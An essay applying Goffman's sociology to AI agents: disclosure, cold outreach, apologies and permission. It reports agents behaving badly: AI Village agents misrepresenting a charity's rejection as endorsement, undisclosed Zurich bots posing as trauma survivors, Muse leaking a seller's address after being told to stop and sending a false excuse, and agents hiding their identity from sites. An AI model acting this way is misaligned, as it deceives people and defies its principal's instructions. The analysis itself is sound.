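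Speed can cause trouble even when nobody loses a turn. According to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026), a software engineer named Alex Wennerberg was trying out an assistant called Instinct in early October when more than 20 new listings appeared in quick succession on his eBay account. eBay took this for a break-in, removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account. The mistake was reasonable, because a sudden burst of activity is a good sign of a thief as long as the rightful owner types at human speed. Every agent that works in bursts makes that sign a little less reliable for everyone else's account.

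### Shops that bar agents and shops that build them a door

Businesses disagreed about how to treat agents in the autumn of 2026. Gazetteer SF reported that many online retailers, including eBay, had recently banned third-party shopping bots, and that some users were finding ways around such policies. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site. *Time* magazine, by contrast, now publishes versions of its articles that agents can parse easily, has opened its archive to them, and has begun to sell advertisements aimed at them, according to Guillaud's *Qui pilote les agents ?* (2026).

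Other sites take a middle position by offering agents a separate connection and controlling what they can do through it. But Guillaud, drawing on Grace Huckins's reporting in *Technology Review*, explains that agents are increasingly able to use the ordinary pages instead. Anything a site shows to people is then visible to agents too, unless the site blocks them altogether. A shop that would happily admit agents on certain terms may end up barring them because it cannot make them use the separate connection.

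Amazon had commercial reasons as well as concerns about order. It has its own shopping agent, which it can steer towards products it wants to promote, and it earns money from sponsored results shown to people as they browse. Guillaud cites a 2025 study by Akshit Kumar's team, which found that agents are less inclined to recommend items labelled as sponsored. When a customer sends an agent, Amazon therefore loses attention it would like to sell. Its claim to that attention is doubtful, since a supermarket shopper is free to walk past every poster or send her brother with a list.

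Still, an agent is not entitled to ignore a refusal just because the reason for it is weak. The Association of Internet Researchers did not have to justify its refusal to Velvet Vale for it to count, and a shop is in much the same position. A customer who thinks the ban unfair can complain, shop elsewhere or press for a law that lets her send a representative. If her agent gets in by posing as an ordinary browser, it settles the dispute in her favour without giving the shop a say. The customer also needs to know about the ban, since she may lose an account with years of purchases over an errand she could have done herself in five minutes.

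### When may an agent write first?

Under Goffman's rule, strangers need a reason to start talking, and a marketplace listing gives them one. Anyone who advertises a keyboard has agreed to be asked whether it is still for sale, and it makes no difference to her if an agent asks. But she has not agreed to hear about a different keyboard, or about an agent that could sell hers faster.

The AI Village, an experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, shows how an acceptable approach can turn into a bad one. Its agents work on shared goals and can send email. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a project on global poverty in which the agents built an online tool for checking which benefits a person could claim and pitched it to nonprofits. A charity that publishes an address for enquiries is in an exposed position, rather like Goffman's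 counter staff, so a single relevant pitch was acceptable. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied with a polite and probably automated rejection.

Heifer had said no, but the agents recorded its reply in their memory as proof that the tool was useful and decided to mention it in all later outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90 per cent. These emails misrepresented Heifer as a satisfied user. They also gave the people who received them a false reason to pay attention, as the men in Carol Gardner's diaries did to people in the street.

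A stranger who mentions something a woman wrote three years ago has normally read it with some care, and she may answer partly because of that care. An agent can find an equally apt remark for each of 500 recipients in a few minutes. A useful test is whether the reason for writing would still hold if the recipient knew how many others had received a similar message. A question about a keyboard she is selling passes, as does an uninvited warning that her passwords are visible on a public page. A pitch fails if it tells each of 500 charities that the sender chose it for its outstanding work.

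A message to someone's personal phone also needs a better reason than one to the address on a shop's website, because people expect strangers to write to the shop, while a message to the phone may arrive during dinner. A seller who has a customer's number because she once bought a lamp from him has a good reason to message her if the lamp turns out to be a fire hazard, but not if he just wants to sell her more lamps.

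During a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the Village's agents had rules against contacting people cold. Such a rule is easy to follow and would have prevented the Heifer emails. It would also prevent the warning about the passwords, so a general rule probably needs an exception for messages that mainly benefit the recipient. Senders are poor judges of that, and an agent with a product to promote is likely to think everyone would benefit from hearing about it. The exception therefore has to be narrow, covering things like a danger or a loss the recipient would want to know about even if she never dealt with the sender again.

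A charity worker on the high street can see a passer-by raise a newspaper or speed up, but an agent whose first email is ignored can't tell whether the recipient is busy, away or annoyed. Since a follow-up takes an agent almost no effort, the agent should treat silence as a refusal unless the recipient has already shown some interest. Usman wrote several times from outside the building, which he was entitled to do because the seller had invited him.

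## Must an agent show what it is and whom it acts for?

An agent should let the people it deals with know that it is software and what it is there to do. Someone should be able to trace it to its principal, but it usually need not give the principal's name. The case for this starts from Goffman's explanation of why strangers can safely ignore one another, though he was not writing about software.

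### Normal appearances

In "Normal Appearances", a chapter of *Relations in Public*, Goffman compared people in public to animals, which graze calmly until something alarms them and then stop everything else to deal with it. A woman reading on a park bench only glances occasionally at the people around her, as long as nothing about them seems out of the ordinary. She takes their normal appearance as a sign that she can safely go on reading.

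This saves everyone much effort, but it also gives anyone who means harm a reason to look ordinary by copying the signs that reassure people. A shoplifter and the store detective following him both browse at a customer's pace.

On a forum, a normal appearance consists mostly of fluent, relevant writing from an account with a plausible name. Until a few years ago, only a person could produce this, so readers could assume that whoever wrote a reply had spent a few minutes on it, would eventually get tired, and had firsthand experience of the job or illness they mentioned. An agent can produce the same writing when none of this is true. If it doesn't say that it is software, it misleads its readers even if its principal never meant to deceive anyone.

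People who know what an agent is can drop these assumptions. Knowing its purpose helps them decide whether to pay attention to it, as the staff could have done if they had known why Chriss came into their restaurant. Whom the agent acts for matters mainly when something goes wrong and somebody has to answer for it.

Pedestrians tell one another much less than this. A walker's body gloss shows where she is heading, but nobody expects to learn her name or her errand. Other people can see that she is human, though, and if she knocks someone over, they can stop her and ask who she is. An agent has to declare some of what a walker's body makes available to others.

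### Drivers, companions and servants

According to *The Individual as a Unit*, the human pilot of a vehicular unit controls it "usually from within". The word "usually" allows for a pilot who steers from a distance, as a principal does when she sends an agent to buy shoes. On this model, any obligation the agent has is also hers, because people blame the driver, not the car, when a car cuts in.

The model works best when the principal directly controls what the agent does. Someone who gives an agent a goal and lets it decide how to get there is more like a passenger who gives a taxi driver an address. We don't hold the passenger responsible when the driver speeds, unless the passenger asked him to. Part of the responsibility for such an agent's conduct moves to the company that built it and decided how it behaves.

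Goffman noticed that a thick shell, such as a car, hides its pilot as well as protecting him. A motorist who has offended somebody can look straight ahead and drive away, knowing that hardly anyone except the police can chase him.

Thick shells are also generally confined to simple movements, but an agent hides its principal better than an armoured car would and can still bargain, argue and flatter. Weight and steel restrict movement on the road, but online somebody would have to impose the restriction as a rule. The less other people can find out about who is behind an agent, the less it should do. An agent with an unknown principal might read public pages or ask for a shop's opening hours. To negotiate a price or publish something about a named person, it should reveal more. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's report on a dispute described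 below, shows that Amazon's terms are stricter, because they require agents to identify themselves and still confine them to the public parts of the site.

Goffman called people whom others perceive as being together a "with", and a person alone a "single". People in a with answer for one another to some extent. If a man is rude to a waiter, the woman beside him may well apologise. Suppose a family is planning a holiday in a group chat, and one sister adds an agent to look up trains. The others can see who brought it, so they know whom to ask what it stores and whom to blame if it books the wrong day. She should introduce it to them before they talk in front of it. If the agent instead posts from her account, they see only a single, and may tell it things they meant for her alone.

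Most agents appear in shared spaces without their principals. Velvet Vale disclosed what it was but not whom it acted for, so subscribers to the AIR-L mailing list encountered what Goffman calls a "single", someone unaccompanied, and had to find out for themselves who its principal was.

The last comparison is with the non-person, which Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* defines as someone who is present but whom others treat as absent. In his classic example, dinner guests keep talking while a servant pours the wine, because they know why he is there and expect him neither to join in nor to repeat what he hears. The status could be demeaning for the servant, but as far as anyone knows, that objection has less force for software.

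An agent that takes the minutes of a meeting could have this status if everyone can see it is there. Servants generally wore something that identified them. If a waiter took off his jacket and sat down among the customers, he would hear the same conversations, but the customers would no longer have chosen to talk in front of a waiter. An agent that listens from an ordinary-looking account puts people in the same position. The obligation falls mainly on whoever brought the agent in, much as a host answered to guests for a servant's discretion, but it is heavier than the host's because an agent can keep a transcript.

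### The accounts on r/changemyview

People post their opinions on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, so that others will argue against them. They award a mark called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling anyone. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses them. The archive holds 1,532 comments posted by 33 accounts on 1,515 threads.

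The experiment compared three kinds of reply: generic ones, ones tailored to the person who had started the thread, and ones from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For the tailored replies, a language model guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The agents had instructions not to prioritize ethical considerations. The system also faked a normal appearance by waiting a random time before posting each reply, presumably because a reply of 226 words, the median length, would have looked odd if it had arrived within seconds.

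The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that the forum's norms prohibited undisclosed automation. They also objected to the profiling and to accounts that had posed as professionals and trauma survivors. Some asked how the researchers could be sure they had been arguing with people and not with other people's bots. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

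Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9 per cent of the comments claimed an identity in the first person, such as an occupation, a nationality or a past as a victim, and nearly 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. The accounts had no occupations and no past, so readers were giving credit for invented experience. Almost three quarters of the comments cited outside sources, and 93.3 per cent disagreed with or corrected the other person. Only two of the 1,532 appealed to the forum's rules or standards. In earlier studies of human comments on the same forum, most made no claim to authority.

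That comparison is loose because the agents and the people were in different threads. A language model did the labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed checked a hundred of its identity labels but relied on another study's validation for the authority labels. The archive also does not record which comments were tailored, so it cannot show whether the profiling changed what the agents wrote.

They conclude that disclosure rules will not be enough, and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves credible. Their data cannot be used to test a disclosure rule, since none of these accounts disclosed anything. A label would probably have undone the false claims to experience, because a reader who knows that an account is software also knows that it never worked as a trauma counsellor. It would have done little about one-sided evidence, which can mislead people just as well when it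 comes from an account labelled as software.

### Muse looks up a bin collection

Tom Loosemore built WhenIsBins, a site that gives British councils' household rubbish collection dates, partly to learn how agents behave. In *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (2026), he describes asking a friend in the United States to have Muse find the dates for the friend's brother in Britain. The site offers two connections designed for software, but Muse used neither. It went through the ordinary pages as a person would and never declared that it was an agent.

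One visit cannot show why Muse did this, and the ordinary pages may have been the easiest to use. The visit did Loosemore no harm. He runs the site for anyone who wants to know about bins and had gone to some trouble to accommodate agents, but he needed his friend's help to tell that he was serving one. He adds that others who have looked more closely suspect Muse of deliberately hiding.

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, over security, privacy and transparency, after first asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon said that Muse had captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Meta had said at the launch that passwords stay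 in secure storage where Muse's AI never sees them, but TechSpot reports no denial from Meta that Muse shopped without identifying itself.

An Amazon spokesman said that shopping applications should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. The second demand depends on the first, because a business cannot refuse an application it does not recognise.

Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* describes an earlier dispute of the same kind, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel firms, which identify themselves when they act for a customer. A courier collecting a meal, for example, tells the restaurant which app sent him. Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so anyone who may shop on Amazon may send software to shop there for them.

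Each comparison fits some errands. A man who buys batteries for his neighbour doesn't have to mention her, and it would be odd if the shop asked. But the shop assumes he is one customer, who can carry only so much and will leave when he is done. That assumption fails for a service that shops for thousands of people at once and holds their passwords.

A group of large banks has published principles for agentic commerce, meaning purchases in which an agent takes part. Loosemore quotes the first principle, that everyone involved should know when an agent is helping with a transaction and on whose behalf it acts. This applies to shops as well as their customers. Someone who asks a shop's AI assistant for the best kettle needs to know that it works for the shop. Loosemore thinks the principle is obvious but doubts whether the companies that build agents will adopt it.

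### Who was shopping, the customer or Perplexity?

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Websites normally recognise a program by its user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the program. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

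In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. Its decision depended on which computers had been in contact. The assistant sends screenshots of what the user's browser shows to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser, on the user's own machine, contacts Amazon. EFF, a digital-rights group, and its allies had stressed this point in a brief supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), and added that the user's password also stays on the user's device.

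The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation. The court took "whoever" to mean a person, and held that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The user was therefore the one who had accessed Amazon.

This is very nearly Goffman's vehicular unit, with the customer as pilot and Comet as the shell. It accounts for who was shopping, but Perplexity had decided that the assistant would not identify itself. A customer who asked it for batteries had probably never heard of a user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. If the whole duty to disclose falls on the customer, it falls on someone who doesn't know that the identification is missing and couldn't add it anyway.

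The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract, which can be an effective remedy. In an earlier case, a data company called hiQ had successfully defended its copying of public LinkedIn pages against the anti-hacking law. Another court later found that hiQ's copying and use of fake profiles had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

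The decision may not help Meta. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, not on the user's own computer. The court left open whether a design different from the one it considered would count as access by the company. But wherever the software runs, the person or shop at the other end knows equally little about what the agent is and whom it acts for.

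### What European law requires

The European Union has made part of this duty law. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

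The disclosure rule makes the company that builds the system responsible, which avoids the difficulty with Comet's customers. It would cover an agent that writes to a man in Lyon about his second-hand bicycle. Usman, who bought Robb's keyboard in Toronto, had no such protection. But the rule doesn't require the agent to name its principal, and it protects only people, so it doesn't apply when Muse reads a web page about bins with no person at the other end.

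The Act requires disclosure, and Jaidka and Ahmed note that it also prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. An agent can break this rule even if it has declared itself.

### Number plates and names

Naming the principal can do harm. Suppose a woman has her agent ask members of a forum for people with bipolar disorder how they have coped with a drug's side effects. The members should know they are answering an agent, but if the agent also gave her name, it would publish her diagnosis. Shops have less to lose from anonymity than they sometimes suggest. EFF points out that Amazon's own privacy notice recommends signing out before browsing to protect one's privacy. It is hard to see why an agent that is only looking should have to reveal more than its principal would if she looked for herself.

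Road traffic suggests a compromise, though Goffman did not discuss it. A number plate lets a witness report a car without learning who owns it, and the authorities can look up the owner if the complaint is serious. An agent could carry an identifier that shows which company runs it, while the company keeps a private record of the principal. If Velvet Vale had carried one, the Association of Internet Researchers could have had someone contact Quinn when it first refused the agent, weeks before the agent wrote to the list.

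A user-agent string is a poor form of identification because anyone can type anything into it. Engineers have been developing a stronger version called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key and the website checks the signature against a published key. This proves whose key the agent used, but not that the agent is honest about its purpose. Goffman's point about predators applies here too, because once people learn to relax around properly declared agents, fraudsters have good reason to declare theirs.

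Plates also reduce privacy. With enough cameras, someone can use a plate to trace everywhere a car has been, and a permanent identifier for each principal would make her errands just as traceable. The company could issue a different identifier for each site, so that shops and forums could not link their records of her. The company could still connect all the identifiers, and anyone who stole its records would learn a great deal about her. Hobbyists who run their own agents, as Quinn did, may have no company to keep the record for them.

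How much an agent should reveal therefore depends on what it is doing. When an agent browses a shop, the risk to its principal's privacy seems greater than anything the shop would gain from disclosure. When an agent publishes accusations against a named person, as MJ Rathbun did against Shambaugh, the need for accountability outweighs the operator's privacy, and the operator should be traceable from the start. Because naming a business doesn't reveal anyone's illness, a business that sends an agent to sell something has little reason to hide its name.

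### When declaring gets an agent turned away

A rule that agents must identify themselves can put those that obey it at a disadvantage. Amazon has barred two OpenAI programs by name in its robots.txt file, a public list of which automated visitors may read which pages. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the list is not legally binding and that bots can ignore it. It therefore stops only programs that use their real names and choose to comply. Perplexity did not identify its assistant, so Amazon had to go to court. A company that builds agents could easily conclude that it is better off hiding them, the effect Kettemann feared on mailing lists. Loosemore warns of an arms race between agents that pose as people and services that try to catch them, and expects consumers to lose it.

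Amazon's advertising business, which earned $68 billion last year according to TechSpot, gives it a reason to turn away even well-behaved agents. If every agent has to declare itself, a dominant shop can use the declarations to shut out its rivals' agents and admit only its own. The EFF argues more generally that competition suffers when website owners can police the tools people use to reach their sites.

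These are good arguments against letting a dominant shop refuse agents for any reason it likes, but they are weaker as a defence of agents that hide what they are. When agents pass as human customers, a shop has to treat every customer as a possible agent, so people who have never used one have to solve more puzzles and are locked out of their accounts more often.

Websites could also give agents more reason to declare themselves. A shop might give declared agents a fast connection and a reasonable number of requests a day, and close the accounts of any it catches in disguise. If a shop is so large that customers can hardly avoid it, a competition authority could forbid it from turning away an agent merely because a rival built it. An agent that declared itself would then risk much less, and the shop could still refuse one that behaved badly.

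Some concealment remains defensible. An investigator checking whether a shop charges some customers more than others cannot send an agent that announces itself, because she would learn only how the shop treats investigators. EFF's brief cites research on such questions, including ProPublica's 2016 analysis of Amazon's shopping algorithm and a field experiment on racial discrimination in the sharing economy. This exception should be narrow. Disclosure would also have spoiled the Zurich researchers' study, but their subjects were private people who had come to argue in good faith. A price check imposes only on a business that has already published its prices.

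Volunteer forums are in a harder position than Amazon because they can seldom detect a hidden agent and have no lawyers to pursue one. They may do better to let declared agents read and search freely but not post, instead of banning all agents. An honest agent could then get most of what it needs without pretending to be a person, and members could go on assuming that the replies they get are from people.

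## Can an agent make amends when it has given offence?

An agent can apologise, undo some kinds of damage and ask before it acts. But its apology is weak evidence of how it will behave next time unless a person or a safeguard backs it up. Goffman's account of how strangers make amends for small offences helps explain why that matters.

### The worst reading of a bump

Suppose a man on a crowded platform knocks a woman's shoulder. He probably stumbled, but she could think that he shoved her or that he is drunk. Goffman called this kind of reading a virtual offence. Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019), in *Constructing apologies*, quote his definition, which covers the "worst possible readings" of an act, whether they make it more offensive to others or more damaging to the person who did it. The man tries to give the bump a harmless meaning because the woman might believe the worst.

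Goffman described three ways of doing this, which the blog post *Erving Goffman's Remedial Strategies* (2007) summarises. In an account, the man denies touching her, or admits it but says he couldn't help it or see it coming ("somebody pushed me"). In an apology, he accepts the blame. In a request, he asks "Can I squeeze past?" and she agrees to the contact before it happens.

Goffman called the whole exchange a remedial interchange. Its full form has four moves, which he called remedy, relief, appreciation and minimization. The man says "sorry", the woman says "that's all right", he thanks her, and she says it was nothing. Many people stop after two moves, or one person just nods. Both can then usually act as though the matter is closed, without deciding whether he was careless.

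In Goffman's view, an apology works by dividing a person in two. One part committed the offence, and the other "stands back and sympathizes with the blame giving". By apologising, the man on the platform agrees with the woman that people should not barge into each other, and she can deal with the part of him that agrees.

Goffman also distinguished this ritual from restitution, in which the offender compensates the victim. A man who spills a stranger's coffee performs the ritual by apologising and makes restitution by buying another cup. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the maintainer Scott Shambaugh, published an apology but left the attack online. Deleting the attack would have been the obvious restitution and would probably have taken less effort than the apology.

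### Do larger offences get larger apologies?

Goffman claimed that apologies are, or should be, proportional to the offences they address. Heritage and Raymond tested this in 2016 on 102 apologies from everyday conversation. They ranked the apologies from a bare "sorry", through "I'm sorry", to versions that also named the offence or explained it. They treated troubles within the conversation, such as misspeaking or interrupting, as minor offences, and refusing a request or missing an obligation as more serious.

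The claim held for minor offences, which mostly got minimal apologies, but not for larger ones, where the relationship between the speakers and the circumstances of the call also affected what they said.

In their follow-up, Heritage and colleagues explain some of the mismatches. A woman who turned down an extra shift said only "I'm sorry", but she had already given her reasons. Another woman, slow to come to the phone, apologised at length because the caller could not see what had kept her. When someone corrects a slip of the tongue, a long apology prolongs the interruption it is meant to excuse.

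The follow-up therefore looks at how people adjust their apologies as they talk. In one call, a young man named Gordon apologises to his girlfriend, Dana, for phoning her home late at night while drunk and upsetting her mother. He first says vaguely that he is sorry about last night, and adds that her mother went over the top. Dana barely responds. He tries again in much the same way and gets no further. On his third attempt, he says that phoning was a bad move and admits what state he was in, and she begins to soften. In Goffman's terms, Gordon's first two attempts were apologies in which he didn't side against the part of himself that made the call.

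In two other calls, people apologise very differently for the same offence, which seems to contradict the claim. Lesley, who runs a local group, phones two women who are going to miss that evening's meeting and have not told her. Joyce, a close friend, offers one short "sorry" and no real explanation. Myra, who is new to the village, apologises five times and describes her childcare problems in detail.

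Heritage and colleagues conclude that proportionality is a standard people use to judge apologies, even when they depart from it. Joyce's apology sounds too small and Myra's too large, and a listener explains the difference by how well each knows Lesley. This makes the claim hard to refute, because one can attribute almost any mismatch to friendship or nerves. Gordon's call is better evidence, because Dana herself treated his first two attempts as inadequate. However, all the calls were in English, and the paper cites research by Ogiermann which found that Russian speakers do not accept "I'm sorry" as an apology unless the speaker also acknowledges responsibility.

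People will probably judge an agent's apology by the same standard, so a bare "sorry" for revealing someone's address would seem like a further insult. Myra gave up time and some pride to make her apology, and Lesley could take this as a sign that Myra cared what she thought. But the length of an agent's apology is poor evidence of such care, because an agent can produce five paragraphs of regret as easily as one word.

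### "Got tied up"

About an hour after Usman gave up waiting for the keyboard, Robb's account sent him an apology. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, gives the text: "Hey really sorry about tonight, got tied up and missed you completely." According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, the account also offered to try another day.

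On Heritage and Raymond's scale this is a fairly full apology, since it stresses the regret, names the offence and gives a reason. But the reason was false. Robb did not know there was anyone to meet, and he had not been tied up.

People tell lies like this too. Dana had made up a story for her mother to explain Gordon's call, and someone who forgets a dinner may say that work ran late. Others often leave a weak excuse unchallenged because they also want the matter closed. Muse's excuse did more harm than most because it hid from Usman that he had been dealing with software, so he had no reason to be warier next time. It also made Robb look like a man who had ignored a family at his door. Goffman's offender divides himself into the one who did wrong and the one who regrets it, but Muse assigned both parts to Robb, who had neither kept Usman waiting nor felt regret for it.

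Muse was franker with Robb, admitting that it had misread his permissions. In form, this is a good apology, because it identifies the mistake and accepts the rule that Muse broke. Robb then told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked some friends to test it. He told the *Guardian* that Muse sent the address to five people.

Only Robb reports the repeat, and its cause is unclear. His earlier "Allow Always" permission may still have applied, or the new instruction may not have reached whatever part of the system was writing the replies. Either way, Muse's admission did nothing to protect the address. Gordon's admission may not stop him from ringing Dana drunk again, but it gives him more reason not to. He has called his phone call a bad move, so she can quote this back to him if he does it again, and he knows that she will be slower to believe his next apology.

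### What could stand behind an agent's apology

Kettemann argues in his discussion of Velvet Vale that a promise presupposes someone who can keep it, and his argument also applies to apologies. If he is right, an agent that writes "it won't happen again" is at best making a prediction.

One reply is that people already accept apologies from companies, which have no feelings either. *Erving Goffman's Remedial Strategies* cites Keith Michael Hearit, a writer on crisis management, for the view that such an apology aims to repair a relationship by accepting the values the offender violated, rather than to win forgiveness. Customers tend to believe an apology if the company pays for the damage and changes how it works. An agent's apology could likewise get its force from what the people around the agent do.

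An agent could start by storing each rebuke in its memory. But Robb rebuked Muse directly and, by his account, it made no difference, so a stored rebuke may not be enough. A check outside the language model is more dependable. Techlicious reports that a second system, Sentinel, already reviews every internet request Muse makes before it goes out. If Sentinel also checked messages for Robb's address, it would enforce Muse's promise regardless of what Muse's memory contained.

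People can use logs to check whether an agent has kept its promises. Meta says Muse keeps a full audit trail, so Robb could in principle find out where his address had gone without recruiting friends to help. Usman can't see the trail, but an apology to him could include the relevant part, such as the fact that no person had approved the sale.

Losses are easiest to reverse when they involve money. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes a protection scheme for purchases made through Muse's payment service that guarantees refunds of up to £1,000 and offers free returns of up to £250. The limits are in pounds, but Muse launched only in the United States, so it is uncertain what the scheme covers. Files are harder to restore. Axios mentions that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta. An agent can restore deleted files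 only if someone kept a copy, so its developer has to prepare for restitution before anything goes wrong.

Nobody can make Usman forget an address, and it is difficult to withdraw information even from an agent. Sataua reports that users of OpenAI's "dots", a rival to Muse, can stop them sharing memory with ChatGPT, but that doing so does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

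If an agent cannot reverse the damage, some person or company has to answer for it. Robb wrote to Usman himself a day later to explain that Muse had taken over his account, and the two eventually made amends. Robb could apologise and offer compensation, but only Meta could redesign the permission screen that had misled him. According to Bot Mutiny, Robb said Meta told him it would make the choice clearer. A principal is thus often well placed to compensate the victim, while the company that built the agent is better placed to prevent a repeat. If the principal alone were liable, the company would have little reason to fix the problem.

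A good apology from Muse would have expressed less regret and given more information. Muse could have told Usman that he had been writing to software, that it had said Robb was at home without knowing whether he was, and that Robb would contact him. It should have promised to do better only if someone had made a change that reduced the chance of another mistake.

### Bystanders who speak for a robot

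People sometimes make excuses for a machine before anyone asks. For *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) recorded 200 conversations between visitors to a Paris science museum and Pepper, a humanoid robot. In one, a man called Tom asks Pepper for a joke, but it keeps dancing and doesn't answer. One bystander explains that it hasn't finished its dance, and another tells Tom that he is disturbing it. Pepper then says that he can make it stop by saying "stop dancing". When he does, it replies that it can't, because it isn't dancing. Everyone laughs, and a bystander says that Pepper is trolling him. The bystanders interpret the malfunction first as impatience and then as a joke.

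In another conversation, a girl named Emilie laughs and jumps towards the robot, which says "pardon?", the software's response when it detects a sound but can't recognise any words. Emilie protests that she didn't say anything. The two people with her tell her that the robot has introduced itself and she hasn't, so she gives it her name. Her companions have turned the robot's failure to understand a laugh into a lapse in Emilie's manners.

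Rudaz and Licoppe say bystanders made such remarks regularly, but they analyse only these two cases in detail and don't count the rest. They also don't claim that anyone meant to cover for the robot. Emilie's companions may have just seen a chance to teach her how to greet people.

People do something similar for one another. Poulson et al. (2017) use the term "projected account" for an excuse or justification that one person offers for another's behaviour, as when someone says that a friend's decision was poor but others have done far worse. The friend can correct a wrong excuse and may feel indebted to the person who made it, but Pepper could not do either.

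In the museum this generosity did little harm. It does more when there is a real victim, as when some commenters took MJ Rathbun's side against Shambaugh. David Singleton of Meta also came close to giving a projected account when he defended Muse in public before finding out what had happened to Robb. Unlike a museum visitor, he had a stake in the excuse and colleagues who could check the logs, so it would have been fairer to check first.

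### A bartender that spills the coffee

In *Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents*, Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues (2023) propose a way for developers to build the ability to make amends into an agent, using the example of an artificial bartender. They separate the functional side of an encounter, such as serving the right drink, from what Goffman called its expressive side, which concerns how people regard and treat one another. An agent can fail at either, so they list typical disruptions of both kinds and ways to recover from them.

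Their simpler design reacts to a disruption after it happens. One component detects that the bartender has spilled a coffee, another selects an apology to suit the local culture, and a third says "I am sorry". Meanwhile the bartender wipes the counter and makes another coffee, so the customer gets restitution as well as a ritual apology.

A second design adds planning so that the repair does not cause a new offence. If somebody asks a stranger an intrusive question about his wife, the bartender changes the subject to the weather rather than to politics or religion, which could make matters worse. Bassetti and colleagues present both designs as proofs of concept and have not tested them.

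Their paper says that artificial agents cannot yet interact at this level. Language models have since made the wording easy, as Muse's messages show, but recognising an offence and choosing a fitting remedy are harder. Changing the subject is kind after an awkward question, but after a leak it would hide something the victim needs to know. Planning might have helped Muse foresee that "got tied up" would offend Usman again once he learned the truth.

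The bartender also has to respond to other people's mistakes. When a customer drops the sugar, apologises and calls himself clumsy, the bartender tells him not to worry, since everyone has days like that. In another example, the bartender asks a customer whether he wants white or brown sugar, and he answers "Yes, please." Asking "Both of them?" would draw attention to his slip, so the paper recommends asking whether he would prefer brown, which lets him correct himself without embarrassment. An agent can do this part of a remedial interchange about as well as a person can, because excusing a small mistake requires no promise about the future.

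### Asking first

Requests suit an agent better than Goffman's other two remedies. Heritage and colleagues describe requests as prospective apologies, but a request depends much less than an ordinary apology on what the speaker feels or will remember. An agent only has to ask, wait and respect the answer, and the other person can see fairly quickly whether it has done so. That person also keeps the chance to grant a favour, which a later apology cannot restore.

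A request also moves some responsibility to the person who agrees to it, as *Erving Goffman's Remedial Strategies* points out. If a woman says yes to "Can I ask you something personal?", she has less reason to complain about the question that follows. This is fair if she had a rough idea of what was coming. When Robb chose "Allow Always", he took on responsibility for acts he hadn't imagined. An agent asking permission should therefore say what it wants to do, with whose information and for whom.

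But an agent that makes specific requests has to make many of them, and each is a small imposition. In one call that Heritage and colleagues studied, a husband asks a doctor to visit his wife, who is doubled up in pain. He seems about to say "I'm afraid I've got to call you out" but changes it to "I'm sorry", apologising even for this request. A principal whose agent asks about every step soon stops reading the questions. Meta's executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which can make them less safe. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. This helps only if the agent classifies the actions well, and Muse evidently sent out Robb's address as part of a routine reply.

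An agent could ask less often by putting the important questions together at the start. Before listing the keyboard, Muse could have asked Robb for the lowest price he would take and whether buyers could have his address before he had confirmed a time. Those two answers would have covered every buyer that day. An agent can't question strangers in advance like this, and if 5,000 agents each asked the forum volunteer for permission to ask a question, she would spend her week on those requests. She would do better to post one notice saying what agents may do without asking her, provided they read it.

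## Can language-model agents pick up norms that nobody has written down?

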